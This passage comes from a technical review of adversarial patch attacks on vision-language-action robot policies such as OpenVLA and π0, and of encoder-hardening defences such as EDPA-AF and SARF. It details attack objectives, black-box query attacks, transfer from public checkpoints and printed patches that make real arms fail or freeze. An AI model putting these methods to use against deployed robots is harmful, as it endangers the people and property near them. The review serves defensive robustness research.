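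Every 1,000 steps, the trainer discards the patch and starts again from random colours. The encoder therefore trains on patches ranging from nearly pure noise to well-developed patterns, and can't rely on memorising a single one. Over the full 50,000 steps, it trains against about 50 different patches. But each is optimised for at most about 1,000 steps, while an attacker can optimise a patch for 50,000. It is unclear whether the additional 49,000 steps make a patch much harder to resist.

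With squared distance as the measure and equal weights on the clean and patched images, the encoder's two-term loss becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\tfrac12\|E_\theta(v) - E_0(v)\|_2^2 + \tfrac12\|E_\theta(v') - E_0(v)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Some algebra shows what this asks for. For each image, the expression inside the brackets equals

$$\Big\|\tfrac12\big(E_\theta(v)+E_\theta(v')\big) - E_0(v)\Big\|_2^2 + \tfrac14\big\|E_\theta(v) - E_\theta(v')\big\|_2^2$$

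The first term, which Sim-CLIP lacks, keeps the midpoint of the clean and patched features at the original clean features. The second term pulls the clean and patched features together, as Sim-CLIP does.

The patched half of the loss resembles FARE, though Xu and colleagues do not cite Schlarmann and colleagues. Unlike FARE, EDPA-AF needs a separate term for clean images, because a patch always replaces part of the picture. Its loss also covers the vectors of all image regions, which FARE's usual loss leaves out.

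Xu and colleagues do not say whether the training also updates the projector. Their notation counts it as part of the encoder, so their formula, taken literally, includes it in the fine-tuning.

The training takes much less compute than methods that run ten attack steps before each update. One attack step and one encoder update on a clean and a patched batch take roughly three forward and backward passes, all through the encoder and projector. The learning rate is 0.00001. Xu and colleagues varied the attack's weights and patch size but report no experiments on the defence's own settings, so it's unclear how much the resets or the equal weighting contribute.

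### What OpenVLA recovered

Xu and colleagues hardened only OpenVLA, the policy that EDPA had hurt most. The table shows failure rates in per cent before and after hardening, then the share of the EDPA-caused drop in success that hardening reversed.

| Suite | No patch | Noise | UADA | UPA | EDPA | Share recovered (EDPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 | 100 → 39.4 | 71% |
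| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 100 → 58.6 | 47% |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 100 → 73.9 | 36% |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 99.6 → 86.7 | 100 → 91.2 | 17% |
| Average | 25.3 → 26.8 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 97.4 → 78.3 | 97.4 → 61.4 | 100 → 65.8 | 46% |

On average, the hardened policy completed 34.2% of its tasks with an EDPA patch in view, while the original completed none. This is a large improvement for such a small change to the policy, but a robot that fails about two-thirds of its tasks is still not very useful.

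A noise patch covers as much of the scene as an EDPA patch, and Xu and colleagues tested both under the same settings. With the hardened encoder, the EDPA patch raised the average failure rate by 39 points, while noise raised it by only 0.4 points, so hiding 5% of the image has almost no effect on the policy. Nearly all of the remaining damage must therefore come from the optimised pattern, which a better encoder could in principle learn to ignore.

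Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch will sometimes cover an important object during training, because the recorded images aren't labelled with object positions. The loss then trains the encoder to reproduce features of an object it cannot see, which could make the encoder worse. The noise results suggest that any such harm is small for patches of this size. Larger patches hurt the undefended policies more, but there are no results for the hardened encoder at other sizes.

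Recovery also varies widely around the average, from 71% on Spatial to 17% on Long. Each cell is an average over three runs of 500 attempts, so sampling error is only about 1 point and cannot explain this variation. The tasks in Long are longer, which gives a small error more chances to ruin the attempt, but length doesn't explain why recovery on Goal is only half that on Spatial. One possible reason, which no one seems to have tested, is that success on Goal depends more on matching the instruction to the picture. The defence has no term for the instruction and treats an error near the target object like an error anywhere else.

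The defence also helped against attacks that were not used in its training. It recovered 50% of the success lost to UPA, slightly more than for EDPA, but only 26% of the success lost to UADA, which still caused failure more than 90% of the time on the Goal and Long suites. UPA and UADA both compute their loss at the robot's actions, so where an attack computes its loss can't by itself explain why UADA is so much harder to resist. Zhang and colleagues report that AGSD, which draws the policy's attention to the patch, causes an average failure rate of 96.6% even with the hardened encoder.

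Xu and colleagues report that hardening raises the failure rate on clean images by an average of 1.6 points (their figures for the four suites give 1.5). This is probably too low. Failure rose by 0.9 to 5.3 points on three suites, and the average looks small because failure fell by 4.1 points on Goal. That fall depends on the original policy's 26.9% failure rate on Goal in their tests. Zhang and colleagues report 20.8% for the same suite in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. Compared with Zhang and colleagues' figures for the original policy, hardening raises failure by about 3.6 points on average, which is still a modest increase.

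### Fixed or re-optimised patches

Xu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised the patches again on the hardened encoder, which is the biggest gap in the results. If they reused patches from the original policy, the 46% was measured against a fixed attack, and an adaptive attack would probably lower it.

Some of the gain could then also come from any change to the encoder's weights, whether or not it was meant to resist patches. Fine-tuning on LIBERO shows how large this effect can be. Without any training to resist patches, the LIBERO version of OpenVLA failed only 75.1% of the time against patches optimised on the base model, compared with 100% against patches optimised on the LIBERO version itself. EDPA-AF brought the failure rate down to 65.8%, not much below that 75.1%. The improvement against noise patches is less open to this explanation, because the noise was not optimised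 against any particular weights.

Later results point the other way. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues tested EDPA-AF on OpenVLA with patches that they had optimised on the original policy. These are success rates in per cent:

| | Goal, clean | Goal, EDPA | Long, clean | Long, EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 77.2 | 26.1 | 51.0 | 8.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed patches | 77.2 | 60.4 | 51.0 | 27.6 |

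The clean rates are identical, so either the two groups tested the same hardened encoders or Zhang and colleagues copied the clean figures. The results under attack differ widely. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, hardening recovered 76% of the lost success on Goal and 51% on Long, measured against their own clean baselines, compared with 36% and 17% in the original results.

If Xu and colleagues re-optimised their patches, that would explain the gap, and their 46% would come from a harder test than it first appears. But a weaker attack in the later paper would produce the same pattern. The earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right, because it gives the same averages for EDPA-AF under EDPA as Xu and colleagues do, without explaining how the patches were made. Xu and colleagues state that they have released their code, so testing one set of hardened encoders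 with and without re-optimised patches would settle the question.

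## Camera attacks aimed at the robot's actions

Even with EDPA-AF's hardened encoder, OpenVLA failed 78% of its tasks against UADA, an attack whose loss is defined on the robot's actions. Keeping the features close to their clean values protects the robot only if the frozen parts of the policy turn small feature errors into small movement errors, and the defence's training does not ensure this.

### From feature error to movement error

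In the policy $A = f(E(v), t)$, the frozen part $f$ amplifies a feature error by at most some factor $L$. If no permitted patch can move the encoder's output by more than $r$, the error in the action is limited to

$$\|\Delta A\| \;\le\; L\,r$$

As an example with invented numbers, if a patch can move the original encoder's features by 10 units, and $L$ is 4 mm of gripper movement per unit, the patch can shift one movement by at most 40 mm. Hardening that reduces $r$ to 1 lowers the limit to 4 mm without changing $f$. The argument is sound, but it needs a true worst-case $r$ and a modest $L$, and nobody appears to have published either number for a VLA policy.

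EDPA-AF training lowers the average error over images and over patches found by a fairly short search, so it does not control the worst case. In the invented example, the average error could be 1 unit while a patch not seen in training causes an error of 6 units, which makes the limit 24 mm.

The direction of the error matters too. For small changes, $f$ behaves roughly like a matrix $J$, so that $\Delta A \approx J\,\Delta z$, and $J$ stretches some directions far more than others. Suppose most directions move the gripper by 0.1 mm per unit and one direction moves it by the full 4 mm. A patch that shifts the features by 6 units in an insensitive direction moves the gripper 0.6 mm, while a patch that shifts them by only 2 units in the sensitive direction moves it 8 mm. The squared distance in the defence's loss is 36 for the first patch and 4 for the second, so training puts more weight on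 reducing the first error, even though it is nearly harmless. An attacker with gradients through the whole policy would look for patches like the second. The defender could weight each feature error by its effect on the action, but this requires gradients through the backbone, and training at the encoder's output avoids that extra computation.

With discrete actions there may be no finite $L$ at all. OpenVLA outputs whichever token has the highest score. Let $m$ be the gap between the best score and the runner-up, and let $L_s$ be the most that any score can change per unit of feature movement. The bound guarantees the same token only if

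$$L_s\, r < \frac{m}{2}$$

because the best score may fall while the runner-up rises. Often the runner-up is the neighbouring bin, and a flip shifts the movement by 1/256 of its range, which hardly matters. But if demonstrators went round an obstacle on both sides, "left" and "right" may score almost equally, and a tiny shift in the features can then reverse the movement. A flip in the gripper token can drop the mug.

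Errors also add up over a task. Suppose that the patch adds an error $b$ at every step and that the policy, looking again, corrects a fraction $c$ of the error so far:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-c)\,e_k + b$$

With illustrative values of $b$ = 4 mm and $c$ = 0.2, the error settles at $b/c$ = 20 mm, enough to miss a handle. If the patch also hides the drift from the policy, $c$ is zero and the arm is 400 mm off after 100 steps. Random errors partly cancel over time, but a patch that stays in view can push the arm in the same direction at every step.

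### Attacks computed through the whole policy

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* defines UADA as an attack that directly seeks the largest possible action error. For each action dimension under attack, the attacker finds the end of the permitted range farthest from the correct action and optimises the patch to pull the policy's output there. Because choosing a token is not a smooth operation, the loss uses a "soft" action that varies smoothly with the policy's output. UPA, from the same paper, is also untargeted, meaning that any wrong movement counts as success. A third attack, TMA, pulls the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen.

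All three need gradients through the entire policy. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared such attacks on OpenVLA in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. Average LIBERO success fell from 76.5% to zero with UADA and to 10.3% with UPA, while a patch of random noise left it at 71.7%. UPA was the weaker attack in these tests, which may partly explain why EDPA-AF recovered about twice as much against it.

An attacker may not see the whole task in advance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, built patches from only the first 10 to 40 camera frames and left them in place for the rest of the attempt. One part of their loss moves the backbone's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and the other steers the arm so that its path bends sharply. The attacker still needs access to the policy's attention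 maps and gradients.

When built from 30 frames, the patches made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.9% for UADA under the same limits. Without the trajectory part of the loss, the failure rate was 67.0%, so targeting the robot's movement did more damage than misdirecting attention alone. These percentages may not be comparable with those of other papers, because UADA patches built from 10 frames reportedly caused only 12.0% failure on the Long suite, where OpenVLA fails nearly half its tasks without a patch. The count may cover only attempts that succeed without an attack.

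In their tests on Long, the patch typically turned the arm 30 to 60 degrees away from its normal direction in the first frame after it appeared, and deviations then built up until many attempts ran out of time. On Spatial, where movements are short and tightly constrained, the robot could often correct small deviations before the end, and patches made from 10 frames caused only 33.4% failure. On a physical arm, a printed patch 18 cm across reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 attempts per condition.

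In the same paper, blurring each image before the policy processed it reduced the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 80.2%. Nie and colleagues found a blur-like first layer in a robust CLIP encoder, but this result suggests that such a layer would probably do little against these patches.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) presents DURA, an attack that can target the robot's action without access to the policy's weights. DURA uses a pretrained image generator to produce a natural-looking patch that pushes the policy towards a chosen action, such as standing still. With gradients through the whole policy, it made OpenVLA fail every task. Without the weights, the attacker submits images and instructions, observes the predicted actions, and uses them to estimate how to improve the patch. OpenVLA failed 86.0% of the time under this version. It failed 39.5% of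 the time with an ordinary picture of the same size and 23.5% with no picture, so the optimisation accounts for most of the damage.

This version needs about 205,000 queries per patch, which would take at least nine hours at OpenVLA's usual six predictions a second. If outsiders can query a hardened policy, they can run an adaptive attack on it even if its weights are secret, so secrecy would not limit them to a fixed attack made on the public model. Han and colleagues did not test DURA on a hardened encoder.

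In a physical demonstration, a Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket froze when a printed patch came into view and resumed when the patch was removed. The paper gives no success rates for this test, so it shows that the effect can survive printing and real lighting, but not how reliably.

Attackers need not use flat patches either. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes adversarial objects that disrupt trajectory planning, task execution and action control.

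### Patches made on public checkpoints

An attacker who can neither access the target's weights nor query it must use a transfer attack. Lu and colleagues designed UPA-RFAS (Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics; not a version of UPA) for this case. Its main losses push the encoder's and projector's features away from their clean values. Two more losses draw the backbone's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble words such as "put" or "left" instead of the current instruction.

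The table shows average success rates on LIBERO, in per cent, for patches made on the public OpenVLA checkpoint for the Long suite. The UADA row is for the version that attacks a single action dimension.

| Patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | OpenVLA-OFT, one policy per suite | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| UADA | 0.2 | 41.3 | 61.0 | 88.5 |
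| UPA-RFAS | 0.5 | 5.8 | 43.5 | 86.0 |

The two attacks do equal damage to OpenVLA, but UPA-RFAS does more damage to OpenVLA-OFT. Neither does much damage to π0, and with 100 attempts per suite, the 2.5-point difference between them on that model could be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues removed one loss at a time to find which ones made the attack transfer, using patches made on real-world images with the base OpenVLA model. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 61.5% under the full attack, 62.5% without the attention loss, 63.5% without the word loss, and 85.8% without the feature losses. About two-thirds of the damage therefore depended on the feature losses, the encoder-level part of the attack that encoder hardening addresses.

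They explain the transfer with a bound that works in the opposite direction to $L\,r$. If the target's features are roughly a linear function of the public model's features, with matrix $M$ and some remainder, then

$$\|\Delta z_{\text{target}}\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(M)\,\|\Delta z_{\text{public}}\| - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(M)$ is the smallest factor by which $M$ stretches any vector, and $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the remainder changes when the patch appears. Damage to the public model's features then guarantees some damage to the target's. A single linear map explained about 65% of the variance between the feature spaces compared.

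A well-hardened encoder would break this guarantee. Its features match the public model's on clean images but barely move when a patch appears, so the remainder must change by nearly as much as the public features do. This makes $\varepsilon$ too large for the bound to guarantee the attacker any effect. That is a good reason to expect hardening to help against transferred patches, but it doesn't apply to attackers who optimise on the hardened policy itself.

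*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also attacks image features but focuses on those of the robot. One loss suppresses the features of the real arm, and another makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. Fu and colleagues made the patches using OpenVLA and real-world images, then tested them in simulation on 12 policies, four each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The average failure rate was 63.7%, up from 13% with no patch. Nearly all of the increase came from OpenVLA, which failed almost every task, and UniVLA. CronusVLA failed 18% of the time, compared with 8% with no patch, so the patches may not transfer well to a new architecture.

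UADA, UPA and TMA averaged only 18% to 21% in the same test, close to the 16% for random noise. Fu and colleagues conclude that attacks on the action overfit to the output format of the model they were optimised on. That is plausible, but their versions of the older attacks look weak. Their UADA patches from real-world images made the four OpenVLA policies fail about 36% of the time, whereas Lu and colleagues report 100% in what appears to be the same test. The gap between VLA-Hijack and the older attacks may therefore be smaller than it looks, at least for policies in the OpenVLA family.

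### Policies that denoise their actions

π0 has no action tokens, and Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, note that UADA and UPA cannot be applied to it directly. Much of what looks like robustness in π0 may just reflect this mismatch.

A flow-matching decoder has no token to flip, but it can still amplify feature errors, because the same faulty image encoding enters all ten of π0's nudges. Suppose that the nudge direction changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of feature error and by at most $L_A$ per unit of error already in the plan. Starting from the same noise, the error after ten nudges is at most

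$$\|\Delta A\| \;\le\; L_z\, r\;\frac{(1+0.1\,L_A)^{10}-1}{L_A}$$

If earlier errors barely affected later nudges ($L_A$ close to zero), the fraction would be close to 1. With a hypothetical $L_A$ of 2, it is about 2.6, because each nudge builds on a plan that is already slightly wrong. The bound is finite, which is better than the token case, but it could still be large.

*DRIFT* (2026) exploits this structure with a patch attack that disrupts the denoising in π0 and its successor, π0.5. The paper suggests that the iterative process is a likely reason attacks designed for token-based policies don't transfer directly to these models. *FlowHijack* (2026) also targets flow-matching policies, but by planting a backdoor during training. DURA's results don't settle much about flow-matching policies. Besides OpenVLA, Han and colleagues attacked π0-FAST and made it fail every task, but this relative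 of π0 outputs tokens.

An attacker can also succeed without targeting the decoder. Wang, Li and Xu found that VLA-Hijack patches cut π0's average success rate from 92% to 21%, even though the attack's losses involve only image features. π0 is therefore clearly vulnerable to patches, and targeting its encoder is one way to attack it.

### Patches that look like robot arms

The evidence suggests that, at least on undefended policies, attacks on the robot's actions mostly don't work by finding small feature errors that the backbone amplifies. If they mainly worked that way, hardening the encoder would be close to hopeless.

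UADA's loss has no term for the robot's appearance, yet Lu and colleagues found that its patches closely resemble the gripper, whether made from simulated or real images. Xu and colleagues had seen a weaker resemblance in their own patches. Wang, Li and Xu then found that a UADA patch changed the features in OpenVLA's encoder mostly around the patch, where they became strongly robot-like, as if a second arm had entered the scene. Although the attack targets the robot's actions, it worked by causing a large, recognisable error in the encoder's features.

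They also added a penalty to UADA for changing the features of the image regions that show the robot. The attack stayed effective with a weak penalty, but its success fell to about the level of random noise with a strong one. This suggests that UADA depends on disturbing how the encoder represents the robot. However, the test covers only OpenVLA on one suite, and any strong penalty might weaken an attack by constraining it. A penalty on changes to the same number of background regions would have been a useful control. The finding also supports the paper's defence, which compares the robot's apparent position with its joint sensor readings.

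Fu and colleagues' explanation is that a policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that it mistakes for the arm makes it plan from the wrong place. This fits OpenVLA well, because it receives no joint angles and can learn the arm's position only from the camera. Lu and colleagues instead regard the patches' resemblance to the arm as overfitting to one robot and one scene, and they attribute the better transfer of UPA-RFAS to avoiding it. But Wang, Li and Xu report robot-like features for UPA-RFAS patches as well, so the encoder may register a patch as an arm even if it doesn't look like one to a person.

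Even unoptimised pictures of robot arms can make these policies fail, which weakens the case for encoder hardening. When Fu and colleagues pasted a plain picture of an arm into the image, OpenVLA's failure rate on Spatial rose to 66.2%, compared with 26.8% for noise. The same picture had almost no effect on CronusVLA. When Wang, Li and Xu added a whole second arm to the scene, OpenVLA's success rate fell to between 1% and 7%, depending on the suite. The success rate of π0, which unlike OpenVLA receives joint angles, fell to 45%.

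Two different faults could explain these results. If the encoder produces arm-like features for a pattern of coloured blotches, the encoder is at fault, and better training can in principle correct it. But arm-like features are correct for a picture of an arm. In that case the fault is in the downstream policy, which was never trained on scenes with two arms and cannot distinguish the one it controls. Fine-tuning in the style of EDPA-AF could still remove the symptom by training the encoder to return the clean scene's features even with a picture of an arm in view. However, the training patches would have to include such pictures, and the encoder would have to learn to leave the pictured arm out of its features while still representing the robot's own arm.

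Even the blotches are evidence only about undefended policies. An attacker's search finds whatever works most easily, which on an ordinary encoder seems to be a false arm. Once hardening stops that from working, the search may instead exploit the smaller, more sensitive directions in $J$, or it may find little that works. Testing this would require optimising UADA again on a hardened encoder and measuring both the feature error and the resulting movement error.

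## Training the encoder to keep the policy's attention in place

EDPA-AF's training loss limits how far the encoder's features move but doesn't measure how the backbone uses them. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang et al., August 2026) adds a loss computed on the backbone attention weights that set how much each part of the image contributes to the robot's next movement. The method, SARF, still changes only the encoder's weights.

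### How a patch captures attention

OpenVLA produces each action token by combining information from the image regions, the instruction and the action tokens before it. In each attention layer, the action token has a query vector $q$, and image region $i$, with feature vector $z_i$, gets a score $s_i$ and a weight $a_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{q^\top W_K z_i}{\sqrt d}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

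Here $W_K$ is a matrix in the frozen backbone and $d$ is the length of the query vector. The sum runs over everything the token can attend to, so the weights add up to 1. The layer then passes on the weighted sum $o = \sum_i a_i W_V z_i$, where $W_V$ is another frozen matrix. (A real layer has many such "heads" side by side, and in later layers $z_i$ is the region's vector as the earlier layers have transformed it.)

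The encoder influences the attention weights because it supplies $z_i$. The weights add up to 1, so a region with a very high score takes weight from all the others. Suppose an action token spreads its attention evenly over the 256 image regions and a patch covers 25 of them. The patch gets about 10% of the attention. If its pattern raises the score of each covered region by 3, its share becomes $25e^3/(25e^3+231)$, or about 68%, which leaves 32% for the mug, the gripper and everything else.

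Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed, searches for such a pattern directly. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{AGSD}} = -0.8\,\bar A_{\text{patch}} - 0.2\,L_{\text{disp}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{misalign}}$$

$\bar A_{\text{patch}}$ is the average attention weight from the action tokens to the regions under the patch in the backbone's last three attention layers. $L_{\text{disp}}$ grows as the patched image's features become less similar to the clean image's, and $L_{\text{misalign}}$ grows as the match between image and instruction changes. These two terms resemble EDPA's losses, except that AGSD compares whole images and EDPA compares individual regions. As with UADA, the attacker needs gradients through nearly the whole policy.

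Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients so that attention would contribute most to the attack, but the coefficients alone don't ensure this. The attention weights add up to at most 1, so their average over 25 regions can't exceed 0.04, while the other two terms can be far larger. Tests that removed terms give better evidence of attention's role. Patches made with only the attention term did more damage to OpenVLA than random patches, as did patches made with only the other two terms, but patches made with all three did the most.

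Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because EDPA uses much the same two ideas without an attention term and still makes OpenVLA fail every task. The result may therefore reflect how AGSD implements its two feature terms more than the importance of attention.

AGSD looks much stronger than EDPA on other policies, with average failure rates of 97.7% versus 64.8% on OpenVLA-OFT and 62.6% versus 46.1% on π0. However, the EDPA figures match those of Xu and colleagues exactly, including the spread between runs, so they probably come from the earlier paper. Random patches also caused more failures on OpenVLA-OFT in the later tests (19.7%, up from 14.3%), which suggests that the later set-up was somewhat harsher and may explain part of AGSD's lead.

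EDPA-AF gives almost no protection against AGSD in simulation. The hardened OpenVLA failed 96.6% of its tasks on average, with failure rates from 90.2% to 99.8% across suites. The defence recovered less than 5% of the lost success, compared with 46% under EDPA. Zhang and colleagues report re-optimising the AGSD patch only for SARF. If they tested EDPA-AF with the patch made on the original policy, the defence is weaker than these figures suggest, because it failed against an attacker who knew nothing about it.

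### SARF's three losses

SARF uses two copies of the policy during training. A frozen copy receives the clean image $v$, while a second copy, whose encoder is being trained, receives the patched image $v'$. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of region $i$ from the frozen copy and $\hat z_i$ the vector of the same region from the trained copy.

Feature anchoring keeps the two sets of features pointing in the same directions:

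$$L_{\text{feat}} = 1 - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \cos(\hat z_i, z_i)$$

SARF's loss resembles the half of EDPA-AF's loss that covers patched images, but it uses cosine similarity, as Sim-CLIP does. Unlike EDPA-AF's loss, it has no term for clean images, so SARF preserves behaviour on clean images only indirectly, through the regions of each patched image that still show the ordinary scene.

Attention distillation trains the policy to attend to the same places with a patch in view as it would without one. For each attention head $h$ and action token $q$, let $P_{hq}$ be the frozen copy's distribution of attention over the image regions and $\hat P_{hq}$ the distribution in the copy being trained. With $H$ heads and a set $Q$ of action tokens, the loss is

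$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h,\,q} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P_{hq}\,\|\,\hat P_{hq}\big)$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no overlap. In the example above, where the patch's share of attention rises from 10% to 68%, the divergence is about 0.20. The loss covers only the action tokens, not the words of the instruction, because the action tokens determine the movement.

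Geometric consistency protects the relations between the regions that matter for the task. Zhang and colleagues estimate how relevant a region is from the frozen copy's attention on the clean image. The relevance $m_i$ is the largest attention weight that any word of the instruction gives to region $i$. The loss then compares the similarity of each pair of regions in the two copies:

$$L_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,(\hat G_{ij} - G_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} + \epsilon}, \qquad M_{ij} = (m_i m_j)^2, \quad G_{ij} = \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

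where $\hat G_{ij}$ is the same similarity computed from $\hat z$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Squaring makes the selection sharp. Two regions with relevance 0.1 count 10,000 times as much as two regions with relevance 0.01, so the background hardly matters. "Geometric" is a loose name, since the loss compares features and not positions in space. It also depends on the original policy attending to the right things. If the word "mug" draws attention to a bowl in the clean image, the loss protects the bowl.

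The full objective weights attention distillation by 1.0, feature anchoring by 0.5 and geometric consistency by 0.3. Only the encoder's weights $\theta$ change, but the gradient of the attention loss has to pass through the backbone to reach them:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{attn}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{attn}}}{\partial \hat P}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat P}{\partial \hat z}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial \theta}$$

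The middle factor measures how much a change in features changes the frozen backbone's attention. Training on this factor penalises the feature errors that move attention most, even when those errors are small. EDPA-AF cannot do this, but SARF loses much of the efficiency of training at the encoder's output.

### Results on OpenVLA

Zhang and colleagues optimised the AGSD patch again on the SARF-trained policy for the last two columns of this table. All figures except the share recovered are failure rates in per cent.

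| Suite | Original, no patch | SARF, no patch | Original, AGSD | EDPA-AF, AGSD | SARF, AGSD | Share recovered by SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.2 | 14.4 | 100 | 90.2 | 17.0 | 97% |
| Object | 11.6 | 11.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 14.2 | 97% |
| Goal | 20.8 | 21.0 | 100 | 97.2 | 26.5 | 93% |
| Long | 46.2 | 46.6 | 100 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 80% |
| Average | 23.2 | 23.5 | 100 | 96.6 | 28.6 | 93% |

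On these figures, SARF nearly solves the problem and barely affects performance when there is no attack. The 56.8% failure rate on Long is high mainly because OpenVLA fails nearly half of those tasks even without an attack. The patch adds about 10 points there, compared with 2 to 6 on the other suites. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small remaining errors in attention build up over longer tasks. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

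SARF also did well against older attacks. Its average failure rate was 26.8% under UADA, 26.0% under UPA and 27.4% under EDPA, compared with 78.3%, 61.4% and 65.8% for EDPA-AF. Under a random, unoptimised patch it was 24.6%. The failure rate under the re-optimised AGSD patch was only 4 points higher, even though the attacker had full access to the defended model.

Zhang and colleagues tested which losses matter by removing them in turn and evaluating each version on Spatial. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

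| Losses used | No patch | Random patch | AGSD | Added by AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 2.6 |
| Without attention distillation | 14.2 | 44.6 | 87.5 | 73.3 |
| Without geometric consistency | 14.0 | 21.5 | 35.8 | 21.8 |
| Without feature anchoring | 31.6 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 5.6 |
| Attention distillation only | 34.7 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Geometric consistency only | 37.9 | 59.8 | 81.6 | 43.7 |

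Attention distillation matters most for robustness. Feature anchoring mostly protects clean performance, since removing it more than doubles the failure rate without a patch but adds little to the damage from AGSD. Removing geometric consistency doubles the failure rate under AGSD, though Zhang and colleagues call the effect moderate.

Without attention distillation, the policy failed 44.6% of the time with a random patch in view, compared with 35.8% for the undefended policy and 19.4% for EDPA-AF. This is odd, because training on patched images to preserve features should not make random patches more harmful. This version may therefore be a poor example of what feature alignment can do, and comparing it with full SARF may exaggerate what attention distillation adds.

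### Does misplaced attention cause the failures?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stabilising where the policy attends works better than aligning its features in general. Their attention maps are consistent with this. When an AGSD patch was in view, the original policy's attention collapsed onto the patch and stayed there throughout the attempt, but under SARF the attention returned to the task.

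Attention maps like these can't show whether a shift in attention causes the policy to fail or is only a symptom. Xu and colleagues had already seen attention move to EDPA patches, even though the loss used to optimise those patches doesn't involve attention. Wang and colleagues made patches from a few camera frames that also shift attention. They treat the shift as an "operational proxy" for changes in how the policy links words to objects, not as a direct causal explanation. Lu and colleagues argue that capturing attention does not guarantee a consistent change in behaviour across models or tasks, and removing the attention loss from their attack hardly weakened it.

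The ablation is better evidence than the maps because it changes the training and measures the result. But the attention loss is the only one of the three losses whose gradient passes through the backbone, so it may help simply by training the encoder to reduce the feature errors that the backbone amplifies. A useful control would replace the attention loss with a loss on the robot's actions and keep the rest of SARF. If that worked as well, the benefit would not depend on measuring the error in attention specifically.

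Attention also can't be the whole story, as the layer's output shows. If a patch changes the weights from $a_i$ to $\hat a_i$ and the features from $z_i$ to $\hat z_i$, the error in the output is exactly

$$\hat o - o = \sum_i (\hat a_i - a_i)\,W_V\hat z_i \;+\; \sum_i a_i\,W_V(\hat z_i - z_i)$$

The left-hand sum is the error from attending to the wrong places, and the right-hand sum is the error from altered information in the right places. Attention distillation mainly reduces the left-hand sum, leaving feature anchoring and geometric consistency to reduce the right-hand one.

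This matters for the adaptive test because an attacker who knew how SARF works would probably try to corrupt the features of the mug or the gripper rather than redirect attention. AGSD is still designed to pull attention onto the patch, which is the effect SARF trains hardest against. UADA's loss is defined on the actions, so its patches could exploit errors in either attention or features. SARF's good result against UADA doesn't show that it would withstand an informed attacker, because Zhang and colleagues describe only the AGSD patches as re-optimised.

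### Trials on a robot arm

Zhang and colleagues also tested a printed AGSD patch on a PiPER, a small tabletop arm. They ran 100 trials of each task in each condition, with varying object positions, camera angles and distances. These are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Original, no patch | Original, patch | EDPA-AF, patch | SARF, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79 | 32 | 51 | 74 |
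| Open drawer | 71 | 23 | 42 | 63 |
| Stack | 66 | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| Average | 72.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 65.0 |

SARF recovered 86% of the lost success and EDPA-AF recovered 36%. Each average comes from 300 trials and has a standard error of just under 3 points, so SARF's 24-point lead over EDPA-AF is very unlikely to be due to chance. SARF's 7-point shortfall from the clean rate is less certain, and the true gap could be much smaller.

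The printed patch seems to be a weaker attack than the simulated one. Under attack, the undefended policy still completed 23% of its tasks on the arm but none in LIBERO, and EDPA-AF, which had almost no effect in simulation, helped noticeably on the arm. All three policies faced the same printed patch, so it was most likely made using the original policy and not adapted to the defended ones. The paper gives no success rate for SARF on the arm without a patch, so it is unknown how much the defense itself reduces performance on real hardware. The patches were 5 to 20 cm across, but the paper doesn't break down the results by size.

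### How much weight the figures can bear

The same group designed the attack, the defence and the tests. This is common for a first paper, but there are also specific reasons to be cautious about this one.

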